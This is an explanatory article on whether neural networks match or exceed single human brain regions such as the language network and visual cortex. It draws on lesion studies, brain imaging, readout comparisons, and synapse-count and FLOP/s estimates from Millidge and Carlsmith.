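# AI models compared with individual human brain regions

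## The claim and three ways to test it

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, and its regions do different work, such as sight, language and planning movement. An artificial neural network, or network for short, is a computer program loosely modeled on the brain. It is made of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and it learns from examples. Some researchers and commentators hold that networks already match or beat single regions of the human brain at the work those regions do, however far any network remains from matching a whole brain. They usually cite the visual cortex and the language areas.

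### Who has made the claim

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, made a very literal version of this claim in 2022. Millidge wrote that, to an engineer, the brain looks like 10 to 15 semi-independent specialised models, each handling one sense or function, with fast connections between them. Millidge compared the size of the human language areas with that of the language models of that year and judged them roughly equal, to within a factor of ten. The models' behaviour seemed to fit this comparison, since they were much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, which probably rely on different parts of the brain.

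Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared AI models with brain regions in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy recalled that once networks had learned to classify images in the early 2010s, people in the field thought they could perhaps put "a check mark next to the visual cortex" and started asking about the rest of the brain. Karpathy likened the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to a piece of cortical tissue because it can learn from text, sound or video. Karpathy also said that the written-out reasoning of newer models is a bit like the prefrontal cortex, but that the hippocampus (memory) and the amygdala (emotion) had no obvious counterpart yet. Karpathy called these analogies imperfect, and no measurements supported them.

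The MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko has come close to making the claim. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, the interviewer asked her whether there is essentially a large language model inside everyone's head. "Pretty much," she answered, but her comparison was with early language models, which learn the regularities of a language and how its words relate. After a November 2025 conference paper, the online magazine Foom went further, writing that AI programs resemble large brain regions, "performing similar functions, and doing so using highly similar signal patterns". But two systems can perform similar functions with similar signals without being equally skilled.

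*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to put numbers on the claim but concluded that its starting assumption, that some algorithms already perform as well as some parts of the brain, "doesn't hold up". Image classifiers did about as well as human raters, so the author matched one of the best with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and planned to scale the estimate up to a whole brain. The post then notes that the visual cortex does more than label still pictures. It works at much higher resolution, combines blurred fragments from successive eye movements into a scene, builds something like a 3D model, follows motion and keeps track of objects over time. Speech recognition was no better a candidate, because networks still could not follow one voice in a crowded room as people do.

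The point about resolution is weaker than it looks because the post counted the 120 million rods in the eye, while only about a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. The other items are a real problem for every version of the claim. A network that matches people at one task has matched a brain region only if that task is most of what the region does.

### Brain regions and networks

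A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others. The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue that covers the brain. Neurons with related functions tend to sit together in the cortex, so it makes sense to divide it into regions.

The visual areas start at the back of the head with V1, which receives signals from the eyes and passes them forward through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT cortex), low on the side of the brain. This chain, the ventral visual stream, supports object recognition. *Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation* describes perirhinal cortex, which is next to IT cortex, as the last stage of the object pathway. The language areas are mostly on the left. Most people have three in the frontal lobe and a couple more along the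 middle of the temporal lobe. Together they form the language network, which has about the same total volume as a strawberry, according to Quanta Magazine.

The region's exact location varies from person to person, so an anatomical map only narrows the search. Researchers find the region in each individual with a functional localiser, a short test that compares responses to two kinds of input. For language, a person reads sentences and then strings of non-words in an MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Tissue that reliably responds more to the sentences counts as that person's language network. Fedorenko's group has scanned about 1,400 people using comparisons of this sort, enough to map where the language areas are likely to be in any given person.

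The localiser also changes which regions count as language regions. Fedorenko would not call Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, a language region, although textbooks have long described it as a centre of language. She excludes it because it plans the movements of speech and is just as active for nonsense words as for real ones. In a 2022 estimate, Millidge treated Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two textbook centres, as the language areas, so that comparison covers slightly different tissue from what a localiser picks out.

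A unit in an artificial neural network is a much simplified neuron. It multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. These weights, often billions of them, make up most of the network's parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the outputs. Comparisons usually pair one parameter with one synapse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), the vision scientist Kate Storrs said that a large majority of people treat synaptic weights as the brain's core learned parameters, though other mechanisms probably store something too.

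Units in a network are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The cortex also has layers, but in a different sense, with six stacked through its thickness. The researcher Adam Marblestone explained to Patel that the layers of a network are more like the way one cortical area connects to another.

When a network receives a photograph of a dog, each unit in a layer takes on a value, and the list of those values is the layer's representation of the photograph. The firing rates of a group of neurons form a representation in the same sense. Because both are lists of numbers, researchers can compare them directly.

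Large language models also have internal divisions. *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way*, from the Swiss institute EPFL, describes units in these models that seem to matter for language. When researchers turned those units off, the models got much worse at language tasks. The models can also reason and solve problems, so comparing a whole language model with the brain's language network means comparing a system of several parts with one region.

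### Three tests

The most direct test reads information out of both the brain region and the model. Experimenters record from neurons in a region, usually a monkey's, while the animal looks at pictures. They then train a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, and labels the picture "dog" when the sum passes a threshold. They set the weights using some of the pictures and measure accuracy on the rest. Applying the same procedure to the units in a layer of a network gives a second accuracy for the same pictures. The readout has to stay this simple because a powerful decoder might do the recognising itself, and its accuracy would then be wrongly attributed to the region. Electrodes record from only a small fraction of the neurons, so the region may hold more information than the score suggests. It is also possible that the rest of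 the brain never uses the information the experimenter extracted.

Surgeons rarely have reason to put electrodes into a human brain, so many comparisons use behaviour instead. Experimenters give people and networks the same task, one that relies heavily on the region in question, and compare their scores. Networks have looked best in this kind of comparison. According to *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* in The Transmitter, they have become the state of the art in modelling the brain, "at least for reproducing outward behavior".

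A comparison of resources sets neurons and synapses against parameters, or an estimate of the brain's computation against a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so it needs no task. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the brain's computing power for the grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, likens the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge in order to build a new one. The count can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few would do. (Builders also have to put the bricks together correctly, so equal size is weak evidence of equal skill.) Resource estimates also share the problem that undermined the LessWrong post, because somebody has to decide which network does the work of which region. Storrs found it hard to say how much of the visual system's task an image-recognition network captures.

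### A person's score and a region's contribution

Behavioural tests don't isolate a single region, because a person's answer about a picture also depends on attention, memory, a decision and a movement of the hand or mouth. The person's score can therefore overstate what the region contributes if other regions help, or understate it if information is lost before the person responds.

An odd-one-out task shows the first case. Two of three pictures show the same object from different angles, and the task is to pick the third, which shows a different object. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (Bonnen, Eldridge and Davachi, 2023) compares the scores of 297 people, a linear readout from monkey IT cortex, and a network layer that predicts IT recordings well, all on the same set of pictures. The network's performance closely tracked that of the IT readout, and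 people outperformed both.

Part of that gap could come from comparing human scores with a small sample of monkey neurons. Better evidence comes from people with damage to perirhinal cortex, who score about as well as the network models of the ventral stream. This suggests that healthy people get their extra accuracy from tissue beyond the stream. On a task like this, a network could score well below healthy people and still match the ventral stream.

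Other tasks show no such gap. In a 2018 experiment, monkeys sorted pictures that blended cats into dogs. Three animals whose perirhinal cortex had been surgically removed, along with the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, did as well as three intact ones, and the experimenters concluded that perirhinal cortex plays no part in perception. Bonnen and colleagues put the same pictures through their stand-in for the ventral stream. A linear readout reproduced the average choices of both groups almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 and 0.99), though it did less well on individual images. If the ventral stream is enough for the task, removing perirhinal cortex should make no difference, so the experiment could not have shown whether perirhinal cortex contributes to perception. This kind of task is more useful for comparing a network with the ventral stream, because the whole animal's score is close to what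 the stream alone can support.

Networks have since matched people on the harder kind. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested a network that had learned to predict depth and camera position from several views of one scene. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 83.0 on odd-one-out problems without any training on them. People scored 78.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A strong ordinary image model, which serves as the network's first stage, scored 28.5. The human score comes from whole people rather than the ventral stream alone, so the image model's lower score does not show that it fails to match the ventral stream. The test also derived the image model's answers from a crude similarity measure, which may have missed some of what the model represented.

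The opposite case, a score that understates what the region holds, dates back to George Sperling's experiments in 1960. Sperling flashed 12 letters and digits in three rows for a twentieth of a second. People could name about four, and viewing them for up to half a second hardly helped. But when a tone just after the display disappeared signaled which row to report, they could usually name the whole row. They didn't know in advance which row that would be, so all 12 characters must still have been available when the tone sounded. Delaying the tone by a few hundred milliseconds eliminated the advantage. Psychologists call this brief, high-capacity store iconic memory. Information that outlasts it is held in working memory, which *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) estimates can hold only about three objects.

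Teeuwen, Wacongne and colleagues (2021), in *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex*, found a likely trace of iconic memory in V1. Two monkeys had to remember three briefly shown pieces of curve until a later cue told them which one mattered. V1 neurons kept signalling their piece for a short while after it vanished. The monkeys answered correctly more often when that fading signal was strong (61% against 52% for one monkey, 57% against 51% for the other). Even with long viewing, they remembered only about 1.4 and 1.2 of the three pieces. An experimenter who had only the monkeys' answers would badly underestimate what V1 had held a moment before.

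Far more information than that can be lost between a brain region and behaviour. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, published in *Cell*, recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. They found that activity in V1 could reveal a difference of 0.35 degrees in the tilt of a pattern. The smallest difference that mice had detected in behavioural tests was almost 100 times larger. Stringer and colleagues attribute the limit on a mouse's perception to the later stages that process signals from the visual cortex, rather than to noise within it. A network that judged tilt better than a mouse might therefore still be far less precise than the mouse's V1.

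The way a test requires answers to be given can also lower scores, for machines as well as people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recounts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is what it is able to do. Later work found that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities too. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* lists Firestone's remedies, which are to limit networks as people are limited, to limit people as networks are limited, and to fit the task to the species taking it. Flashing a picture for a fraction of a second limits people in the second way, because it prevents the repeated looks that a network processing one still image does not get.

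## What single regions do, from brain damage and imaging

A network can outperform a brain region only if the region performs a particular task. Neuroscientists look for that task by scanning the brain to see when the region is active, and by studying what people can no longer do after the region is damaged. Neither method is enough alone, because a region can be active during a task it doesn't contribute to, and injuries rarely affect only one region.

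### Language and thought

On brain scans, the language network appears to be specific to language. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) report that it responds to speech, writing and sign language, and during speaking as well as listening. Its response to language is at least twice as strong as its response to anything else they tested, including music, arithmetic, faces, gestures and working out what somebody else believes. It responds little or not at all to computer code, even though people read code much as they read text.

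Researchers can test whether other abilities need the language network by studying people in whom it is damaged. Aphasia is the loss of language after a brain injury, most often a stroke. People usually recover fairly quickly from a small injury to the network, so severe and lasting aphasia tends to mean widespread damage. If people use the language network to reason, someone with severe aphasia should reason badly.

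Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The study used arithmetic problems in which order matters, as it does in sentences. Swapping the man and the lion changes the meaning of "The man killed the lion", just as swapping the numbers changes the answer to 59 − 13. When the men matched spoken sentences of this kind to one of two pictures, they got 49, 32 and 38 right out of 100, no better than guessing. On the subtractions, they got 40, 35 and 37 right out of 40.

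Brackets gave a similar result. An expression such as 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4] nests one part inside another, as a sentence can nest a clause. The men solved 45, 52 and 43 of 64 bracket problems, and rarely made the mistake of working from left to right. None of them could put together a new clause, yet all three could write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still below 2, and so on. They calculated without the tissue they had lost, but Varley and colleagues couldn't tell whether arithmetic has its own system for handling structure or shares one with language that the men could no longer apply to words.

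Some patients lose part of their arithmetic along with their language. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still mostly add and subtract but had severe trouble multiplying and dividing. One explanation is that people memorise multiplication tables as strings of words. But Varley's three patients did well even on the tables for 13, 15 and 18, which they had never learned by heart, so there must be other ways to multiply.

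Logic is a harder case, because many philosophers have thought that people reason in sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, scanned healthy adults on several kinds of puzzle. In one, people guessed the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. The language network responded slightly more to guessing a rule than to applying one, but the difference between sentences and non-words was over four times as large. In another, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The network responded to these problems, as expected for problems written in sentences, but it responded no more to the hard ones than to the easy ones. This suggests that it processed the sentences while other regions did the deduction.

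Kean and colleagues then gave puzzles without sentences to two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as many as healthy people find. On a standard test with geometric patterns, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. S.A., who was 78, appears to be one of the three men Varley had tested two decades earlier. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* also reports results from S.A. and from P.R., another of the three. Much of the evidence for thought without language therefore comes from a few unusually well-studied people.

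That last experiment shows that a region's response on a scan doesn't prove that the region is necessary for the task. When healthy people judge the meaning of pictured events, their language network responds to some degree, but S.A. and P.R. could still make such judgements.

Some researchers doubt that these patients had lost language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* says the case studies use "severe aphasia" for people who have mostly lost grammar. In the same researchers' own work, people who could not produce meaningful language or even match single words to pictures did badly on reasoning tasks. The paper suggests that the patients in the case studies could still talk to themselves silently. Varley's scores support part of this, since all three men matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture.

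Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke large enough to destroy language often also damages neighbouring reasoning areas, so losing both abilities is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Both sides seem partly right. The case studies show that adults can calculate and reason with almost no grammar. It's less clear that they could do so without words, although S.A. and another of Varley's patients, S.O., handled number words poorly and did their sums in digits.

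The evidence on understanding other minds is also mixed. The usual test is a story in which somebody holds a false belief, for example about where an object is after another person has moved it. Fedorenko and colleagues cite several people with aphasia who still pass such tests. But *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports that 14 people with a degenerative form of aphasia did worse than healthy people on false-belief tests that used videos without words, and that their ability to produce grammatical sentences was the best predictor of their scores. However, a degenerative disease spreads, so it is even more likely than a stroke to damage regions near the language network.

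Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) draw the broad conclusion stated in their title, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. This applies to adults, but a child may well need language to acquire some of the concepts that an adult with aphasia can still use.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, used this evidence to divide the ability to use language into two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, a grasp of the situation and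 a sense of what other people think. Telling a 15-year-old "you can't go to a bar" takes grammar, but it also requires knowing something about the law and applying it.

The language network supports formal competence. Functional competence also needs the regions for reasoning, memory and social understanding, which keep working in people like S.A. This greatly limits what a comparison with the language network can cover. If a language model writes a legal argument, the network is a fair comparison for the model's grammar and choice of words, but not for the argument itself.

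Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time to be close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, and patchy in functional competence. The second judgment is out of date, because models have since become much better at reasoning. But this improvement doesn't give them a further advantage over the language network, which doesn't do the reasoning in people. Likewise, a model that reasons badly may still be as competent in English as the language network.

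The language network's task may be narrower still. It responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a coherent passage, so some other part of the brain must keep track of the story. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that the network works on chunks of perhaps eight to ten words at most, and that it responds as strongly to sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to sensible ones. She called it "a pretty shallow system". A language model that keeps track of a plot over a whole novel is therefore doing something the language network doesn't do.

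### Is the language network one thing?

Popular accounts of the claim tend to compare language models with "Broca's and Wernicke's areas". This is a poor name for the language network, partly because researchers define both areas by location and have never agreed on the borders. Whatever borders they choose, the tissue inside has several functions. *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area* describes patches that respond more to sentences than to non-words, next to patches that respond more to non-words and support demanding tasks in general.

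The original patients' symptoms don't support the name either. Paul Broca's patient could say only the syllable "tan". According to Fedorenko and colleagues, he had lost the ability to plan the movements of speech but had no other problem with language or thought. They suspect that Carl Wernicke's patients had damage to an area that picks out speech sounds, which responds as strongly to an unfamiliar language as to a familiar one. On this reading, the two areas are next to the language network, with Wernicke's area passing speech sounds to it and Broca's area turning its output into speech. An estimate based on the two areas, like Millidge's, therefore leaves out part of the network, such as the front of the temporal lobe.

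Some researchers doubt that there is a language network. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the functional localiser circular because it selects tissue that responds preferentially to sentences, and researchers then report that response as a finding about the tissue. Fedorenko's group uses separate data to find the regions and to measure them, but this addresses only the statistical part of the objection. Drijvers and colleagues also argue that averaging over many kinds of sentence hides activity that spreads across the whole brain, and that reading isolated sentences in a scanner hardly resembles conversation.

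A newer study by Cory Shain and Fedorenko answers the charge of circularity well. They took 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people and looked only for regions whose activity rose and fell together, according to Stanford Report's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026). In each person, one of the networks they found responded strongly to language and to little else. A very similar network still appeared when they removed all the data from language tasks. The data came from Fedorenko's own laboratory, but a Northwestern University study, *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* (Salvo, Anderson and Braga, 2025), also traces a language network from connections within individual brains. That network matches in detail the regions that a reading task activates.

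In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) searched scans of 772 people for language areas outside the usual ones and found 17, including parts of the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Most of these responded more strongly to language than to a hard spatial memory task. Language processing therefore extends well beyond the left frontal and temporal lobes, but all the language-selective areas together take up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter. Comparing language with one spatial task is a weak test of selectivity, so some of these areas may also do other things.

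Drijvers and colleagues also imagine a surgeon cutting out the language network, keeping it alive in a vat and feeding it text. They find it implausible that the network would understand the text, and it's hard to disagree. The localisers' own account implies the same answer, because they place knowledge and reasoning elsewhere in the brain. The two sides mean different things by "language". Conversation, with its faces, gestures and shared history, surely uses much of the brain, and the language network could still handle one part of it.

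A more general objection is that the brain reuses its regions. Michael Anderson and Luiz Pessoa, among others, argue that a region takes part in many tasks and that its contribution depends on which other regions it is working with at the time. Peter Hagoort applies similar reasoning to language in *MUC (Memory, Unification, Control) and beyond*. He thinks that parts of Broca's area make their own contribution to language, but that each area in the language network usually joins other networks too, and that its contribution depends on the areas it is working with. If so, it would be hard to judge how good one area is at language on its own.

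Localisers reply that much of the apparent reuse comes from averaging scans across people. Language areas vary in position and lie right next to general-purpose areas, so averaging mixes the two and makes a single spot on the average brain seem to serve many functions. When Fedorenko's group located the language areas in each person separately, all but one showed no response to arithmetic, working memory or tasks that require self-control, according to *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*. The group once included an area in the angular gyrus, further back in the brain, but dropped it after finding that it also responded strongly to meaningful pictures.

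For language, the evidence so far favours the localisers. It shows that the language network is selective for language, but not that the network could do its job alone.

### Losing one part of sight

Damage to the visual cortex can remove one visual ability and leave others intact. The best-known example is prosopagnosia, or face blindness. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* lists several patients who could no longer identify faces but still recognised other kinds of object. Two people, CK, who had acquired the opposite problem, and AW, who had had it from early life, struggled with everyday objects but could still identify faces. Their cases make it less likely that prosopagnosia occurs only because faces are harder to recognise than other objects, so that a slightly damaged recognition system fails on them first. If that were the reason, anyone who struggled with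 everyday objects should struggle with faces too.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the textbook pattern. *Persistent task-specific impairment of holistic face processing in acquired prosopagnosia* describes DS, an architect who had a stroke in his late 40s. He could not recognise Winston Churchill with the bow tie covered up, or the Queen without her crown, although he recognised objects normally. But he had also lost the ability to find his way along routes and to picture things in his mind. His stroke had damaged both sides of the brain, so his case can't show whether the three losses come from one region or three.

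Studies of lifelong face blindness have disagreed. Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016), in *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, tested 10 people and found no clear case of someone who had trouble recognizing faces but not objects. The people who were worst with faces also tended to be worse with objects. Gerlach and Starrfelt (2024), in *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, ran the same tests on 21 new people and got the opposite result. The larger sample deserves more weight, but the reversal shows that the result depends heavily on which patients volunteer.

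A person can also lose only the ability to read. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a patient of Joseph Dejerine who could no longer recognise letters or written words but could still copy their shapes, recognise objects and even write. Researchers later used scans to find an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe that responds to letters, but only in scripts the person has learned to read. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so this area must come to respond to letters through learning.

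Brain damage can also impair the ability to see motion while sparing other visual abilities. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, L.M., with damage on both sides towards the back of her brain. She could see colours and recognise objects, but moving things seemed to jump from one position to the next. Pouring tea was difficult because the liquid looked frozen and she couldn't see the cup filling up.

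These cases are good evidence for specialised regions within the visual cortex, which makes it hard to justify a single verdict on whether a model matches the whole of it. A network that names objects in photographs may match the tissue that CK had lost the use of, but that isn't evidence that the network matches the regions that process faces or motion.

Even V1, the first visual area of the cortex, does more than relay an image. In mice, its neurons also carry signals about the animal's movement and position. This may be less true of monkeys and people, whose visual systems are much more specialised. But in a 2019 study of 307 neurons in monkey V1 by Santiago Cadena and colleagues, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variance in firing for only about half of the neurons. The other half weren't necessarily doing something else, since some of the variation is noise and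 some neurons may not have responded to the pictures used. Still, comparing a network only with the neurons that respond reliably leaves out part of V1.

### What the tasks might be

Even if the language network deals only with language, there is more than one way to describe what it does, and whether the network or an AI model performs better depends on the description.

One candidate for the network's task is predicting the next word, since its activity varies with how hard the coming words are to predict. If that is its task, language models do it better than people, and already did when Mahowald and colleagues wrote. But the brain might predict words only to understand them faster, in which case the models are better only at something that helps the network do its task.

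Fedorenko prefers to describe the network as a store of links between words and meanings, used in both directions. During listening, it breaks an utterance into familiar chunks, which point to meanings stored elsewhere in the brain. During speaking, it finds words for a vague thought. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) similarly treat a word as an index into a codebook shared by a community, while the content is in the listener's mind. A model trained only on text can learn how the entries relate to one another, but it has to infer their content from neighbouring entries. They compare this to people born blind, who learn most of what animals look like from conversation and do worst on colour.

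On this description, the result depends on what the task includes. A good language model can probably choose the right pointer about as well as the language network. If the pointer also has to lead to something the system has seen or tasted, a text-only model has nothing for it to lead to, and neither would a language network isolated from the rest of the brain.

Third, the impressive part may be learning the links at all. Children learn them from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads, and if an early stroke damages the left side of the brain, a child can develop a working language network on the right. People easily outperform language models by this standard, although a child learning to talk uses far more than the language network.

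The visual cortex raises the same difficulty. Labeling objects is a poor description of its task, because a label is a word and the visual cortex doesn't produce words. Neural networks became serious competition on that task years ago. Fedorenko describes inferotemporal (IT) cortex as a store of bits of object shapes, cut off from what the person knows about the world. A fairer task is to produce a representation from which the label is easy to read, which a linear readout measures.

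The alternative is that the visual cortex builds a model of the scene that a person can use to walk, reach and catch. Networks that work from several views of a scene, like the one Bonnen and colleagues tested on 3D shapes, are a first step toward this, but one shape task tests only a small part of it. L.M. could have identified a teacup for an examiner but couldn't fill it safely, which shows how much the two descriptions differ.

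## Estimates from neuron counts, computation, energy and learning data

To avoid the dispute over what a brain region's task is, one could compare the region's resources with a network's: connections, computing power, energy and examples to learn from. Millidge tried this with connections in 2022, and the calculations are short enough to check.

### Counting synapses

Millidge began with the 16 billion neurons of the cortex. Most of the brain's other neurons, about 70 billion, are in the cerebellum, but nearly all are tiny cells with around five synapses each, so a neuron count exaggerates the cerebellum's importance. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites reports of people with no cerebellum who have only mild intellectual problems, though others have severe ones.

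Pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex, have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Millidge used 1,000 for every neuron because other types have fewer and the number is easy to work with. That gives 16 trillion synapses for the cortex's 16 billion neurons. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the cortex is about 90 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020.

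For language, Millidge took Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which cover three of the roughly 50 areas on the standard anatomical map of the cortex, or 6%. The post estimates that they contain 400 to 700 million neurons, and so 400 to 700 billion synapses. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion parameters, which is within that range. But 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is 960 million, which have nearly 1 trillion synapses, almost twice PaLM's parameter count. The post's figures would be right if the language areas were 2.5% to 4.4% of the cortex. Millidge called 6% "a little high", so the lower numbers may include an unstated correction.

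The inputs are a bigger problem than the slip. The areas on the map differ greatly in size, so three of the 50 may not make up 6% of the tissue, and 1,000 synapses per neuron is the bottom of the range. Synapse density provides a cross-check. Human cortex contains about 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or 150 billion per cubic centimetre. If the strawberry-sized language network fills 10 to 20 cubic centimetres, it has 1.5 to 3 trillion synapses, three to six times PaLM's parameter count. Carlsmith's figure of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain also suggests that 16 trillion is too low for the cortex. But Millidge claimed only that the sizes matched to within a factor of ten, and the density-based estimate is within that range.

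This comparison is harder to repeat for newer models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI does, and its Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) each have about 1 trillion parameters, almost exactly the corrected count for Millidge's language areas. However, Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one word, so it isn't obvious which number to compare. (Most of the brain's synapses are idle at any given moment too.) Kimi K2 also writes computer programs and solves mathematical problems, which the brain's language network does not do. It can do far more than PaLM but is only about twice the size, so the large improvement in language models between 2022 and 2026 didn't come mainly from adding parameters.

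### Where the match breaks down

Millidge applied the same method to sight and hearing, and it failed for both. The visual cortex takes up about 30% of the cortex, which gives it some 5 trillion synapses. Good image classifiers of the time had around 100 million parameters, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, had about 900 million. If one parameter were equivalent to one synapse, these networks would have needed to be 5,000 to 50,000 times larger to compete with people, but they were plainly closer to human performance than that. Hearing takes up about 7% of the cortex, or 1.1 trillion synapses, but OpenAI's Whisper, with about 1.6 billion parameters, could transcribe speech almost as well as a person.

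So the rule worked for one ability out of three. In a later post, Millidge thought the most likely explanation for the puzzle was that the comparison is unfair, since the visual cortex does much more than an image network. In the same post, Millidge estimated that the visual cortex has around 100 billion parameters, 30 to 50 times fewer than in the first post, and didn't explain the change.

Millidge's second explanation was that networks reuse their weights. An image network typically has small filters that each detect one simple pattern, such as an edge, and it applies the same filter at every position in the picture. The brain can't copy the strength of one synapse to another, so it needs separate synapses for each position. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) describes a network whose first layer has eight filters with 9,000 weights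 each, for a total of 72,000. The network applies each filter at 1,296 positions, so tissue that did the same work without sharing weights would need 93 million synapses.

A saving of that size throughout the visual cortex would explain much of the gap. It is unlikely to be that large everywhere, because edges look the same across a scene but more complex patterns are less interchangeable. Millidge also doubted that reuse explained the whole gap, since newer image models are mostly transformers, which don't slide filters over the picture. But as a reader pointed out, a transformer also reuses weights, because it applies the same set to every patch of the image. Reuse would also explain why language looked different. The brain hears words one at a time and processes them with the same tissue, just as a language model reuses its weights from one word to the next.

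There are other reasons not to equate a synapse with a parameter. Some imply that a synapse count overestimates the brain's equivalent number of parameters, others that it underestimates it, and nobody knows the net effect. Synapses are noisy and can probably store only a few bits each, fewer than a parameter in most networks. But a synapse can change on fast and slow timescales at once, and the branches of a neuron may do some processing of their own. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina at Stanford, recalled an estimate of about five such sub-units per neuron. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charge into and out of a neuron, which are far more numerous than synapses.

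### Carlsmith's functional method

Counting operations instead of parameters accounts for reuse, because a network repeats the multiplication each time it uses a weight. The functional method, one of the approaches in Carlsmith's report, takes the computation used by a program that can already do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain.

For the visual cortex, the comparison is with EfficientNet-B2, a fairly small image classifier. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person when both get five guesses per photograph. Classifying one photograph takes about 10⁹ floating-point operations. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

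The comparison also requires an estimate of how much of the brain the model replaces. Carlsmith could not find a reliable neuron count for the visual cortex, so he used a range of 1 to 10 billion, or roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's total. Only part of the visual cortex's capacity can go to tasks like labelling pictures, so he tried three shares: 10% of the visual cortex, 1% of it, and 1% of V1 alone.

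The last step corrects for the ways EfficientNet-B2 performs worse than a person. Multiplying its computation by 10 would account for resolution, because the network takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while each eye sends signals along about a million nerve fibres. Multiplying by 100 would allow for a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith also tried 1,000, but admits to pulling that number "out of thin air".

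The whole-brain estimate is then the program's computation per second, multiplied by the correction and divided by the share of the brain. In the middle case, this is 10¹⁰ × 100, divided by 0.01% to 0.1%, or between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| Case | Share of visual cortex | Share of whole brain | Correction | Estimate for whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | × 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
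| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | × 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | × 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The highest figure is 30,000 times the lowest. A factor of ten comes from uncertainty about the number of neurons, and the rest comes from two inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up". The report mentions one possible basis for the first input. In recordings from monkey V1, the activity of image classifiers could account for about 7% of the variation in firing, which might suggest a larger share than 1%. But a model that predicts 7% of the variation in a region's activity doesn't necessarily do 7% of the region's work.

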